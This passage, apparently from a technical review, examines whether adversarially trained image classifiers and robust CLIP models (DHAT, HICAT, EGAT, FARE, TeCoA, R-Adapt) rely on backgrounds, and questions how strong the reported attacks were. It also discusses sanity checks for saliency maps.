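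The theory does not settle what to expect from robust CLIP either. FARE and TeCoA train against ℓ∞ attacks, for which the evidence of increased reliance is weakest. Their training data could also matter more than the attacks. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites research showing that reliance on spurious features depends more on the data a model learns from than on how it is trained. Fine-tuning on ImageNet could therefore change CLIP's reliance on context even without attacks. If FARE and TeCoA did rely more on backgrounds than ordinary CLIP, testing whether adversarial training was responsible would require comparing them with a copy of CLIP fine-tuned on the same pictures without attacks.

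## Whether training should move attention back to the object

When a robust classifier's attention map highlights background such as grass, developers can train the model to respond less to backgrounds, or leave it alone because the background may be useful. Largely the same researchers have recommended both approaches. In 2024 they proposed subtracting the background's influence, and in 2026 they argued that this discards information the model needs. Both proposals build on inverse adversarial training, the method behind UIAT.

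### Inverse adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training shows the model an attacked picture with its correct label. Many later methods also ask the model to give similar answers for the attacked picture and the clean one. TRADES, a widely used example, minimises

$$L_{\text{CE}}(f(x),y)+\omega\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

where f(x) is the model's list of class probabilities, $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss and ω is a weight. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two lists of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ.

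The KL term does harm when the model gets the clean picture wrong. If the model gives a clean sheep a 60% probability of being a dog, training pulls the attacked sheep towards "dog" as well. Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, replaced the clean picture with a better target. They change it slightly so that the model becomes more confident of the correct class, using PGD with the sign reversed:

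$$\check x^{\,t+1}=\Pi\big(\check x^{\,t}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L_{\text{inv}}(\check x^{\,t},y))\big)$$

Π keeps the total change within the budget, and α is the step size. An attacker would add the gradient term to raise the loss. Here the minus sign lowers it, and the result $\check x$ is an inverse adversarial example. With $\hat x$ for the attacked picture, the training loss is

$$L_{\text{UIAT}}=L_{\text{CE}}(f(\hat x),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\check x)\,\|\,f(\hat x)\big)$$

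Later in training, an average of the model's current and earlier answers for $\check x$ replaces $f(\check x)$, which makes the target steadier.

The U in UIAT stands for "universal". To save computing time, Dong and colleagues keep one inverse perturbation per class and update it with a single step per batch. Every sheep picture therefore gets the same pattern of changes, wherever the sheep stands. This pattern cannot follow the outline of a particular animal, so it may work best by strengthening colours or textures that count as evidence anywhere in the picture. This could be one reason UIAT encourages a response to backgrounds, though nobody seems to have compared UIAT with the version that computes a separate perturbation for each picture.

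### Shifting or spreading

The evidence that UIAT moves attention comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used Grad-CAM maps on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. They reported that stronger inverse perturbations increase the maps' overlap with the background but not with the object. The paper presents the overlaps as graphs, without a table of values, and does not state how many pictures were used.

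The pattern, a higher background score without a higher foreground score, can appear while attention still covers the whole object. Suppose the reference map marks 4 of 16 patches as foreground, and the model's map at first covers exactly those 4. An inverse perturbation makes the response stronger and wider, so the map now covers the same 4 sheep patches and 4 more on the grass. The IoU with the foreground falls from 1 to 4/8, or 0.5, and the IoU with the background rises from 0 to 4/16, or 0.25.

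Zhang and colleagues note that inverse perturbations strengthen the response overall, so spreading probably explains at least part of the result. The foreground share defined earlier would be a clearer measure, because it falls only if the background gains relative to the object.

### Subtracting the background

Their remedy is debiased high-confidence adversarial training (DHAT). It starts from a Grad-CAM map M of the clean picture. The map comes from a separate, already trained ResNet-18, not from the network in training. Every pixel where M is below a threshold counts as background. DHAT keeps these pixels of the inverse adversarial example, sets the others to zero and runs the result through the network. This gives the background logits $\check z_B$, the class scores that the network produces from the background alone. With $\check z$ for the logits of the whole inverse example, the corrected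 target is

$$\check z^{*}=\check z-\check z_B$$

A KL term then pulls the answer for the attacked picture towards this target instead of towards $\check z$.

DHAT also has a foreground term, which splits $\check z$ into a part that points in the same direction as $\check z_B$ and a remainder, and rewards a large remainder:

$$L_{\text{FLOE}}=-\Big\lVert \check z-\frac{\check z\cdot\check z_B}{\lVert\check z_B\rVert^2}\,\check z_B\Big\rVert$$

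This loss is meant to make the network's answer for the whole picture differ from its answer for the background alone. But doubling all the logits also doubles that difference, without changing the balance between object and background. The network can therefore lower the loss partly by becoming more confident, although the other loss terms limit this.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts separately. The last column shows the robust gap, which is accuracy under attack on the training pictures minus accuracy under attack on the test pictures.

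| Parts added to UIAT | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 55.0% | 48.4% | 3.8 |
| Corrected target | 78.8% | 56.6% | 49.5% | 2.0 |
| Foreground term | 78.5% | 56.2% | 49.7% | 2.1 |
| Both | 79.3% | 57.2% | 50.3% | 0.8 |

Each part helps a little, and together they add almost 2 points under AutoAttack. The table has no error margins, so the small difference between the two parts may be due to chance.

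### Whether location explains the gain

Neither part of DHAT's loss includes the trained network's own attention map. Even so, in the paper's graphs, the network's maps overlap more with the reference foreground and less with the background than the maps from UIAT or standard adversarial training. This shows only that the maps and the accuracy improved together.

DHAT's subtraction also gives the network a less confident target whenever the background supports the correct class, an effect that has nothing to do with location. Suppose a network's logits are 6 for "sheep", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "boat", which give "sheep" a probability of 98%. If the grass alone gives 3, 1 and 0, the corrected logits are 3, 1 and 1, and the probability of "sheep" falls to 79%. Less confident targets can make a network less prone to memorising its training pictures. Label smoothing deliberately makes targets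 less confident, and Zhang and colleagues left it out of their training to avoid a conflict with their own method.

The results for UIAT are compatible with this explanation. As the inverse perturbation grew from 4/255 to 12/255, UIAT's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 52.1% to 50.9%, and its robust gap grew from 9.4 to 14.4 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to reliance on the background. However, stronger inverse perturbations also produce more confident targets, which could have the same effect. Dong and colleagues had already added a term to $L_{\text{inv}}$ to prevent extremely confident predictions.

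A good control would subtract the logits of a random region of the same size, or lower the target's confidence by the same amount without any mask. The paper includes neither, but its comparison of different masks is a partial test. Masks from SAM, a model that outlines objects, raised DHAT's accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.1% to 56.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 52.2% for UIAT. Accuracy also fell sharply when the threshold was so high that parts of the object counted as background. The choice of pixels to subtract therefore seems to matter, and softer targets alone are unlikely to explain the whole effect. But better masks may also change how much DHAT softens the target, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the two effects.

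Another difficulty is that the logits attributed to the background may contain evidence from the object's outline. Setting a sheep's pixels to zero leaves a black region in the shape of a sheep, and robust networks respond strongly to large shapes.

### Keeping useful context

Luo and colleagues criticise DHAT for treating every background as harmful. They took 50 pictures from each ImageNet class, removed the backgrounds with SAM masks and measured how much accuracy changed. Many classes lost accuracy, while others lost little or gained. The researchers conclude that context is a useful prior for some classes and a confounder (a misleading correlate) for others.

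The general point is plausible, since a snowplough is easier to recognise in snow. The ranking of individual classes is less reliable. If removing the background changes whether the answer is correct for a fifth of the pictures, and is as likely to correct an answer as to spoil it, the accuracy on a class of 50 pictures will typically move by about 6 percentage points by chance. Pictures of objects on blank backgrounds are also unusual, so a network may fail on them because they are unfamiliar rather than because the context is missing.

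Their method, high-confidence causally aligned training (HICAT), keeps DHAT's two parts but adjusts their strength for each picture. To judge the background, they cover the object with random noise, which gives a second picture x′. A separate ResNet-18 then estimates the probability of the correct class y for both versions. The paper defines the score with separate positive and negative parts, but it simplifies to

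$$b(x)=\frac{d}{|d|+\xi},\qquad d=p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x')$$

where ξ is a constant that prevents division by zero. Luo and colleagues interpret a positive score as a helpful or neutral background and a negative score as a harmful one. Another small network learns to predict b from the picture, so that nobody has to compute it at every training step. Its prediction g sets the amount of subtraction:

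$$\check z^{*}=\check z-w\,\check z_B,\qquad w=\frac{1-g}{2}$$

When g = 1 the target doesn't change, and when g = −1 the method subtracts the whole background, as DHAT does. The foreground term has weight 1 − |g|, so it acts mainly when g is near zero.

The score doesn't measure what the explanation requires. Since d appears in both the numerator and the denominator, b mostly records the sign of d and not its size. Taking ξ = 0.001, three pictures would get these scores:

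| Picture | Probability with the object | Probability with the object covered | Score b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The background holds no evidence | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.999 |
| The background is almost enough by itself | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Covering the object helps | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.98 |

A useless background and a very useful one get almost the same score. HICAT would subtract the background only when the picture is easier to classify without its object, which is rare. A background that the network uses as a shortcut usually falls in the second row, because the object still adds a little, so HICAT would not subtract it.

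The published figures for the predictor fit this reading. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the true scores and a mean squared error of 0.035. If the predictions have no systematic error, the scores have a variance of about 0.035/(1 − 0.89²), or 0.17. If all the scores were also close to either 1 or −1, only about 4% of them would be negative. This is a rough inference, and a histogram of the scores would show whether it is right.

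### HICAT's gains over DHAT

HICAT nevertheless has the best results of the three. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, with clean accuracy in brackets, for the same type of convolutional network:

| Dataset | UIAT | DHAT | HICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 40.2% (62.6%) | 41.7% (65.9%) | 42.9% (67.1%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.2% (82.9%) | 53.1% (84.0%) | 54.6% (85.9%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.0% (57.7%) | 30.2% (59.1%) | 31.2% (62.4%) |

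In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, HICAT was 1.3 points better than DHAT under AutoAttack and 1.2 points better on clean pictures.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the adaptive part was responsible by fixing g at 0 for every CIFAR-10 picture, so that the method always subtracted half of the background logits. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 53.0%, just below DHAT. Giving every picture the average score of its class raised it to 53.7%, and the full method, which scores each picture individually, reached 54.6%. The adaptive weights therefore seem to account for the whole advantage over DHAT, but it is much less clear why they help. If nearly all scores were close to 1, HICAT would hardly change UIAT's target, yet it beats UIAT by 2.4 points. Either the few pictures with negative scores have a large effect, or the predictor gives intermediate values that work for some other reason.

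Comparing the mask experiments in the two papers casts further doubt on the explanation. Both used the same type of network on CIFAR-10, and these are the accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Source of the mask | DHAT | HICAT |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 53.1% | 54.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.0% | 55.1% |
| SOLO, a segmentation model | 54.9% | 55.6% |
| SAM | 56.4% | 56.1% |

HICAT's advantage over DHAT under attack disappears with the best masks. Its adaptive weights may help by limiting the damage when a poor mask labels part of the object as background. If the advantage came from preserving useful context, it should remain with an accurate mask, because DHAT would still subtract all of the context. With SAM masks, HICAT still led by 1.8 points in clean accuracy, possibly because it preserves context.

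A smaller experiment on a ResNet-18 adds little. The full HICAT method reached 79.28% clean accuracy, 57.21% under PGD and 50.25% under AutoAttack. The earlier paper reports the same three figures for the full DHAT method, but with a robust gap of 0.81 instead of HICAT's 2.07. The HICAT paper does not explain the match. If both sets of figures are correct, the adaptive weights did not improve accuracy on this network.

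### Explanation-guided adversarial training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, put the attention map into the loss itself. Their method, EGAT, combines four terms:

$$L=L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{egl}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{reg}}$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on clean pictures. The adversarial term $L_{\text{adv}}$ penalises differences between the predicted probabilities for the clean and attacked pictures, and between their Grad-CAM maps. The regulariser $L_{\text{reg}}$ trains the classifier on blends of two pictures from the same class and favours compact maps. The explanation term $L_{\text{egl}}$ compares the Grad-CAM map with a guide map that shows where attention should be.

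Earlier methods took the guide map from human-drawn outlines, which are expensive. EGAT uses a greyscale copy of the picture, on the assumption that contrast and brightness often correspond to meaningful content. This is a weak substitute for an outline, because the guide map is brighter on the object only when the object is lighter than its background. For a black sheep in snow, the map is bright on the snow, and the explanation term rewards the network for attending to the background.

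The researchers tested ResNet-50 networks on eight sets of pictures, four of everyday objects from different collections and four of wild animals from automatic cameras at different locations. EGAT was far more accurate under attack than the competing methods. On one collection, LabelMe, it reached 55.7%, while no competing method exceeded 7.3%.

Almost none of this robustness came from the explanation term, which trains the network to attend to the object. Without that term, accuracy under attack was the same on LabelMe, higher on five of the other sets and lower on two. The average over all eight sets was 58.1% without the term and 56.5% with it. With the explanation term but without the adversarial term, accuracy on LabelMe was only 11.3%. The adversarial term was clearly responsible for the robustness, but it also penalises changes in the map, and Chen and colleagues did not test it without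 that penalty.

They argue that the explanation term is worth having because it makes the maps more faithful to the prediction. They measure this by comprehensiveness, which is how much the predicted probability falls when the region that the map scores highest is removed. Even this benefit is inconsistent, because the term raised comprehensiveness on four of the eight sets, in one case from 59.7 to 86.5, and lowered it on the other four.

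### Performance under changed backgrounds

The argument for suppressing the background is that the network will then work in unfamiliar settings, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. They treat the robust gap as a measure of spurious correlation, but it compares performance on training and test pictures from the same dataset. If 80% of the sheep in both sets stand on grass, a network that relies on grass does equally well on both, so the gap does not measure that reliance. A large gap is a sign that the network has memorised details of the training pictures, which may or may not be in the background.

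Luo and colleagues removed backgrounds to find out which classes need them, but did not compare HICAT with DHAT on changed backgrounds. Their transfer tests include ImageNet-C, which doesn't change the setting. Measuring the background gap on ImageNet-9 would be simple and could show that HICAT's preserved context makes the network more fragile when the background changes.

Chen and colleagues came closer, because they trained networks on one of four collections of object pictures and tested them on the other three. EGAT averaged 65.9% accuracy on clean pictures across the twelve combinations, compared with 61.5% for ordinary training. The collections differ in background, but also in viewpoint, style and choice of objects. The researchers also did not repeat this test without the explanation term, so the gain may come from the adversarial term or the blended pictures.

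They offer a theoretical reason to expect stability. If two pictures show the same object on backgrounds that differ by Δ, the change in the model's output f is at most

$$\lVert\nabla_{\text{bg}}f\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert+\frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

where $\nabla_{\text{bg}}f$ is the gradient on the background of the original picture and κ limits how fast the gradient can change. This bound says little about new scenery. With the colour values from the earlier example, swapping a meadow for the sea makes the second part of the bound about 1,900 times larger than a typical perturbation does. The proof also treats the attention map as the gradient at the pixels, whereas EGAT trains on Grad-CAM.

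One result supports directing attention to the object. Chen and colleagues replaced the greyscale guide with human-labelled ones for networks that appear to have been trained on Caltech101. Accuracy rose from 38.2% to 40.2% on LabelMe, from 39.0% to 45.4% on SUN09 and from 46.6% to 56.8% on VOC2007. Everything else in the loss stayed the same, so the better guide must have caused the gain. When they instead added heavy noise to the greyscale guide, accuracy fell on all three datasets. These accuracies are for clean images, and the paper does not report whether the human-labelled guides also helped under attack.

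Correct outlines therefore seem worth obtaining when a classifier has to work in unfamiliar places. Without them, the gain from a better attention map is often small, as with LaSt-ViT's effect on CLIP's classification accuracy, or comes from something other than the map, as with Comp-TGA. Someone who mainly wants a classifier that doesn't depend on the background could also train on pictures with random backgrounds. This almost eliminated the background gap for Xiao and colleagues, without using an attention map.

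There is less reason to intervene in FARE and TeCoA. Their first attention module is nearly constant, so it can't be an important source of context, and moving its attention back to the object might make its output easier to attack.

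## How much class discrimination survives the shift

FARE and TeCoA are less accurate than ordinary CLIP on unaltered pictures. Average accuracy over 16 datasets is 69.8% for CLIP, 56.2% for FARE and 49.6% for TeCoA, so the fine-tuned models have lost about 20% and 29% of CLIP's clean accuracy. Some of that loss may have nothing to do with attention. If FARE's first attention module adds almost the same output to every picture, and the later layers still receive the features of every patch, the shift to the background might not remove anything the model needs to tell classes apart.

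### What adversarial fine-tuning costs

The averages hide large differences between kinds of picture. Schlarmann and colleagues measured clean accuracy for the larger CLIP model that chatbots such as LLaVA use, before and after fine-tuning with a budget of 4/255:

| Pictures | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9% | 70.4% | 75.2% |
| Everyday objects (Caltech) | 83.3% | 84.7% | 78.4% |
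| Car models | 77.9% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
| Flower species | 79.2% | 58.1% | 38.4% |
| Textures (DTD) | 55.2% | 43.8% | 38.0% |
| Satellite pictures (EuroSAT) | 62.6% | 18.3% | 22.5% |
| Average of 13 datasets without ImageNet | 73.1% | 61.1% | 54.2% |

FARE recognises everyday objects as well as CLIP does, but it has lost most of its ability to tell types of land apart in satellite pictures, where guessing among the ten classes would give about 10% accuracy. When Schlarmann and colleagues halved the training perturbation budget to 2/255, FARE's average accuracy rose to 67.0%, which recovered half of the drop.

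Tests of finer distinctions gave similar results. Nie and colleagues had CLIP and FARE match photographs from the Flickr30k collection with captions. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 86.0% of the photographs and in the top ten for 99.2%. For FARE, the figures were 78.3% and 97.7%. FARE usually ranks a correct caption near the top but is worse than CLIP at choosing between similar ones.

In tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, LLaVA's score on general questions about pictures fell from 74.5 to 68.3 when it used FARE as its image encoder. Its score on questions that require reading text in the picture fell proportionally much more, from 37.1 to 27.6. Letters consist of thin strokes, which a model that favours broad areas of brightness may miss. LLaVA also became worse at judging whether an object was in the picture, and its score on that task fell from 84.5 to 76.3.

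Adversarial fine-tuning therefore does remove information about the class, or at least makes it harder to use.

### Early and late layers

The first attention module is about equally constant in FARE and TeCoA, yet TeCoA loses 6.6 points more clean accuracy on the 16 datasets, so most of that difference must come from something else. Schlarmann and colleagues point to the training objective. TeCoA's training compares pictures only with the descriptions of ImageNet's classes, so it does nothing to preserve their match with other descriptions. This would explain why TeCoA is slightly better than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet but only half as good on car models. If the published TeCoA model has the same constant first block as the version that Nie and colleagues measured, a model with such a block can still distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes as well as ordinary CLIP does.

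The hybrids of CLIP and FARE help show where the loss occurs. Their clean accuracy on ImageNet fell as FARE's early modules went in. On four other datasets of everyday objects, it fell at first and then levelled off, but on flowers, food and cars it kept falling as the middle and deep modules went in.

Nie and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that the deeper layers have adapted too closely to the classes in ImageNet. The curves support this better than they support any claim about how much the early layers reduce accuracy. In a hybrid with only FARE's first modules, CLIP's second block receives input unlike its training input, and this mismatch alone could lower accuracy. Replacing more modules should gradually remove the mismatch, since FARE's layers were trained together. Accuracy on flowers and cars keeps falling anyway, which suggests that FARE's deep layers are themselves worse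 at these classes.

*Tug-of-War No More*, a paper on combining fine-tuned models with their originals, reaches a compatible conclusion about individual weights. Some changes from fine-tuning improve both clean and robust accuracy, while others improve one and reduce the other. Adding all the changes at reduced strength gives a nearly linear trade-off between the two accuracies, because it doesn't distinguish between these kinds of change.

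### CLIP with a fixed first attention output

R-Adapt is the closest thing to a controlled test of the first attention module. This defence combines a blur with a fixed array that replaces some or all of the module's output. It keeps CLIP's deep layers unchanged, so changes to those layers can't contribute to any loss of accuracy.

The blur multiplies the contrast of each pattern in the picture by

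$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2D_0^2}\right)$$

where D is the number of light-dark cycles across the picture and $D_0$ is usually 40. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a pattern of 20 cycles keeps 88% of its contrast and one of 80 cycles keeps 14%. The finest possible pattern, 112 cycles, keeps 2%.

Nie and colleagues took arrays not only from FARE but also from TeCoA and from TGA, their name for the text-guided attention method of Yu and colleagues. For each source, this table compares CLIP with the blur and the array to the fully fine-tuned model, by average clean accuracy over the 16 datasets:

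| Source of the array | CLIP | CLIP with blur and array | Fully fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 69.8% | 64.5% | 56.2% |
| TeCoA | 69.8% | 65.5% | 49.6% |
| TGA | 69.8% | 65.7% | 56.3% |

The blur and the array together cause a loss of 4.1 to 5.3 points, compared with 13.5 to 20.2 for full fine-tuning. By this estimate, the early changes account for a fifth to two fifths of the loss from full fine-tuning. The attention module's true share could be smaller, because the estimate includes the effect of the blur and does not allow for the later layers adapting to the array. The share for the early layers as a whole could be larger, since FARE's own embedding layer may discard more than the blur does.

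An even more drastic version needs no fine-tuned model. It takes the array A from ordinary CLIP's response to a white picture and computes the new attention output as

$$\hat h=1.2A-0.8h$$

where h is CLIP's own first attention output. Whatever that output contains about the particular picture now enters with its sign reversed, at 80% of its strength. Average clean accuracy is still 66.2%, which again suggests that CLIP hardly needs its first attention step for most of these datasets.

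#### The effect of the array alone

Nie and colleagues also tested the blur and the array separately on four datasets. These are the clean accuracies:

| Change to CLIP | Caltech256 | SUN397 (scenes) | Food101 | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 66.8% | 90.8% | 54.8% |
| Array only | 88.3% | 67.2% | 84.1% | 42.2% |
| Blur only | 87.3% | 64.9% | 85.8% | 52.0% |
| Both | 86.9% | 65.9% | 80.6% | 46.2% |

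The fixed array doesn't lower accuracy on objects and scenes. It lowers accuracy by 6.7 points on food and by 12.6 points on satellite pictures, where the drop is almost a quarter of CLIP's accuracy.

The paper does not state which version of R-Adapt produced these figures. With both parts in use, the accuracies under attack are within about 1 point of those for R-Adapt+, the version with a trained array. The training-free version does clearly worse under attack, but the figures don't rule out the version with FARE's array. If the table shows R-Adapt+, a fifth of the original attention output remains, because that version computes 0.8A + 0.2h. Its array was also trained on labelled pictures, which may explain the tiny gains on objects and scenes. The averages for versions that keep none of the original output, such as the one with FARE's array, are therefore better evidence that CLIP can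 do without that output.

Food and satellite pictures may suffer most because their classes depend on texture. Crop fields, pastures and many dishes have no distinctive outline. Ordinary CLIP's first attention step follows edges and textures, so a fixed output would remove that information. CLIP relies heavily on fine detail. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the loss gradient was strong well into the middle and high frequencies.

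But texture can't be the whole explanation for EuroSAT. The blur removes fine texture and lowers accuracy by only 2.8 points there, much less than the array does. EuroSAT's original pictures are also just 64 pixels wide, so they contain little fine detail once enlarged for CLIP. And FARE lost only a fifth of CLIP's accuracy on DTD, which consists entirely of textures, compared with 71% on EuroSAT. On satellite pictures, the array may remove a comparison between patches, such as how regularly a pattern repeats. Or CLIP's confidence on these pictures may be so low that almost any change to its early layers alters many answers. Testing the array alone on DTD would help to separate these explanations.

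### Whether the attacks were strong enough

The figures for clean accuracy involve no attack, so they are fairly easy to trust. Those for accuracy under attack are harder to accept. In the R-Adapt paper, FARE and TeCoA lose almost nothing when an attacker changes the pictures. Schlarmann and colleagues, who attacked each model directly, found much larger losses for models with the same training budget:

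| Model and source of the figures | Clean | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, Nie and colleagues | 56.2% | 53.3% | 52.8% |
| FARE, Schlarmann and colleagues | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |
| TeCoA, Nie and colleagues | 49.6% | 48.7% | 48.2% |
| TeCoA, Schlarmann and colleagues | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |

The two groups used different collections of datasets, which could explain a difference of a few points, but not 20. Part of the gap comes from the choice of attack. Nie and colleagues label their main results "AutoAttack", but the averages match those for APGD-CE, the first attack in that set. Schlarmann and colleagues added a second, targeted attack. Even so, doubling the perturbation budget of a direct attack should noticeably lower accuracy, and here it hardly does. Under another attack, C&W, TeCoA's accuracy is 48.7% at 1/255, 48.8% at 2/255 and 48.7% at 4/255.

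The likeliest explanation is that Nie and colleagues computed the attacks on ordinary CLIP and then showed the same altered pictures to every model. Researchers call this a transfer attack. It is much weaker, since a change that exploits the weaknesses of one model may miss those of another. Schlarmann and colleagues tested the difference with captions written by LLaVA, scored by how well they match human ones. With FARE as the encoder, LLaVA scored 102.4 on clean pictures and 40.9 under a direct attack. On pictures altered to fool chatbots with ordinary CLIP, it scored between 105.3 and 108.8, as if nobody had attacked it. (The score exceeds the clean one probably because the attacked pictures were a sample of 500.)

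Several details in Nie and colleagues' work fit this explanation. With FARE, the share of photographs matched to the right caption fell only from 78.3% to 77.3% under attack. PGD reduced R-Adapt+ to 53.5% accuracy and APGD-CE reduced it to 57.2%, although APGD-CE is normally the stronger attack. That can happen with transfer attacks, because a change tailored more closely to CLIP need not do more harm to a different model. For Qwen3-VL, they describe generating the attacked training pictures against the chatbot's own encoder before optimising the array, whereas standard adversarial training generates new attacks on the changing model at every step.

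The group's rectification paper shows the same pattern with a smaller CLIP model. FARE's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 48.0% to 45.9% under an attack of 4/255, whereas the larger FARE model fell from 70.4% to 33.3% in the direct test. Accuracy sometimes rose under attack. TeCoA recognised 5.2% of clean aircraft and 7.9% of attacked ones, and the accuracy of Nie and colleagues' own defence rose from 22.7% to 31.2%. A direct attacker could leave a picture unchanged, so an attack should not raise accuracy on the same pictures. Different samples might explain some of these increases.

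This doesn't prove that the attacks were transferred, because the R-Adapt paper doesn't specify which model Nie and colleagues attacked. But ordinary CLIP's accuracy falls to zero under the same attacks, so they work on the model they would have been made for if they were transferred.

If the attacks came from ordinary CLIP, the evidence that robustness arises in the early layers is much weaker. Part of the large gain from FARE's first modules would only reflect how quickly a hybrid stops resembling CLIP. An attack that exploits CLIP's sensitivity to fine patterns will fail once a different embedding layer responds to other patterns, even if a new attack on the hybrid would succeed. The same doubt applies to the Shapley values of the attention heads and to R-Adapt's own robustness, but not to the measurements of the first block's output or the clean accuracies.

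R-Adapt might still offer some protection against a direct attack. An attacker who knows about the blur would have to use broad, smooth changes, which were inefficient against CLIP in the rectification paper. Smooth changes needed a budget of about 16/255 to do the damage that fine patterns do with 2/255. A fixed array doesn't present a similar obstacle, because the attacker can calculate gradients through the residual connection. Repeating the hybrid and R-Adapt experiments with attacks on each altered model would show how much of the reported robustness is real.

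### Robustness without the shift

TGA might show whether a model can become robust without shifting its attention, since its training keeps the similarity map close to that of ordinary CLIP. In the comparison by Nie and colleagues, TGA's accuracy was 56.3% on clean images and 50.2% under attack, while FARE's was 56.2% and 52.8%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that shifting attention adds little robustness and does not reduce clean accuracy.

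However, TGA constrains a map made from the final patch embeddings, while FARE's shift occurs in the attention weights of the first layer. A model could satisfy TGA's training objective and still develop a constant first block. Nie and colleagues did not report how constant TGA's first attention output is, but they put its output for a white picture into CLIP as a fixed array. Accuracy under attack was 51.4%, compared with 55.6% for FARE's array. The two first blocks therefore probably differ, although R-Adapt also used a stronger blur with TGA's array, which may explain some of the gap.

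As the PGD budget rose from 1/255 to 4/255, TGA's accuracy fell from 53.8% to 49.6%, while FARE's fell only from 54.5% to 53.7%. If the attacks were made directly against each model, this result would mean that FARE is more robust. But they may have been designed to fool CLIP and then transferred, in which case we would expect the same result simply because TGA's training keeps it closer to CLIP. FARE's small advantage is therefore not good evidence that background attention helps.

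TGA kept its similarity map close to CLIP's but still lost as much clean accuracy as FARE, so preserving the map was not enough to preserve the ability to distinguish classes.

### Lost information or a lost match with the text

All these accuracies depend on how well a picture's embedding matches the embedding of a short description. A picture's embedding can match the wrong description even when it still contains enough information to identify the class. For example, FARE might separate pastures from forests quite well but place both closer to the description of a river than to their own.

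*Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* established this distinction for ordinary networks that relied on backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the final layer on pictures in which the background did not predict the class, and this greatly improved accuracy on pictures with misleading backgrounds.

This result may not hold for robust models, because adversarial training changes the features themselves. The Waterbirds test by Moayeri and colleagues retrained the final layer of robust networks, but on pictures whose backgrounds mostly matched the bird. That training rewards the new layer for using the background, so a poor score doesn't show that the features lack information about the bird.

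The equivalent test for FARE would be to train a new final layer on clean, labelled satellite pictures and do the same for ordinary CLIP. If the two reached similar accuracy, fine-tuning would have mainly damaged the match between images and text. If FARE remained far behind, its image encoder would have discarded information about the class. Repeating the comparison with R-Adapt would then show how much of that loss a fixed first attention output can cause.

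## Tests that separate the explanations

Training a new final layer could show how much class information FARE retains, but not which part of the picture it comes from. A location score can't show this either, because two classifiers with the same map get the same score even if only one of them needs the background. Researchers need dependence tests to tell the two apart, but they should first check whether the map depends on what the model has learned.

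### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and recomputed its saliency maps. Random weights contain nothing learned from the training data, so a map that stays the same cannot explain what the trained network learned. They randomised the layers one at a time and also cumulatively, starting at the output. They also compared maps from networks trained on shuffled labels with maps from networks trained on the true labels.

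Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the model's weights were randomised, as they should. Guided backpropagation maps barely changed even when all the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines without any training. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several layers had been randomised, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the original map. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so shapes in the picture appear in the map.

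This weakens the evidence from Itazuri and colleagues, who found that guided maps highlighted the main object in both ordinary and robust networks, because a random network might have produced similar highlights. It may also explain why, in the study by Santos and colleagues, guided backpropagation was the only method that did not give robust networks a higher ratio of object to background attribution.

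A background map that stays the same when the model's weights are randomised is misleading as an explanation of what the model has learned. If the map changes, any of the explanations could still be true, because a map can depend on the learned weights without showing where the evidence comes from. For example, FARE computes its first-layer attention map before any later layer runs, so randomising all the later layers would leave the map unchanged while reducing the classifier to guessing.

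One weakness of the check is that its result depends on the data, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the result also depends on how the random weights are chosen. It suggests that random weights make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a gradient map could change for that reason alone.

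### Gradient maps with a known answer

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested gradient maps on artificial pictures in which the location of the evidence was known. Each picture had two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained a pattern of lines that was the same for both classes. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their answers.

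Even so, the gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted the pattern as well as the digit. The researchers call this feature leakage, because the map for one picture also highlights places where the digit appears in other pictures. When they put the digit at the top of every picture, these maps highlighted only the digit.

Leakage can provably occur in a simplified network. Suppose a picture has ten blocks and the evidence is always in one of the first five. The gradient can then be equally large on all five and zero on the rest, so the foreground share would be 20% even though the network gets all its evidence from one block.

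Adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. To see whether this held for real pictures, Shah and colleagues ranked the pixels of each picture by gradient and trained new networks on either the top or the bottom k%:

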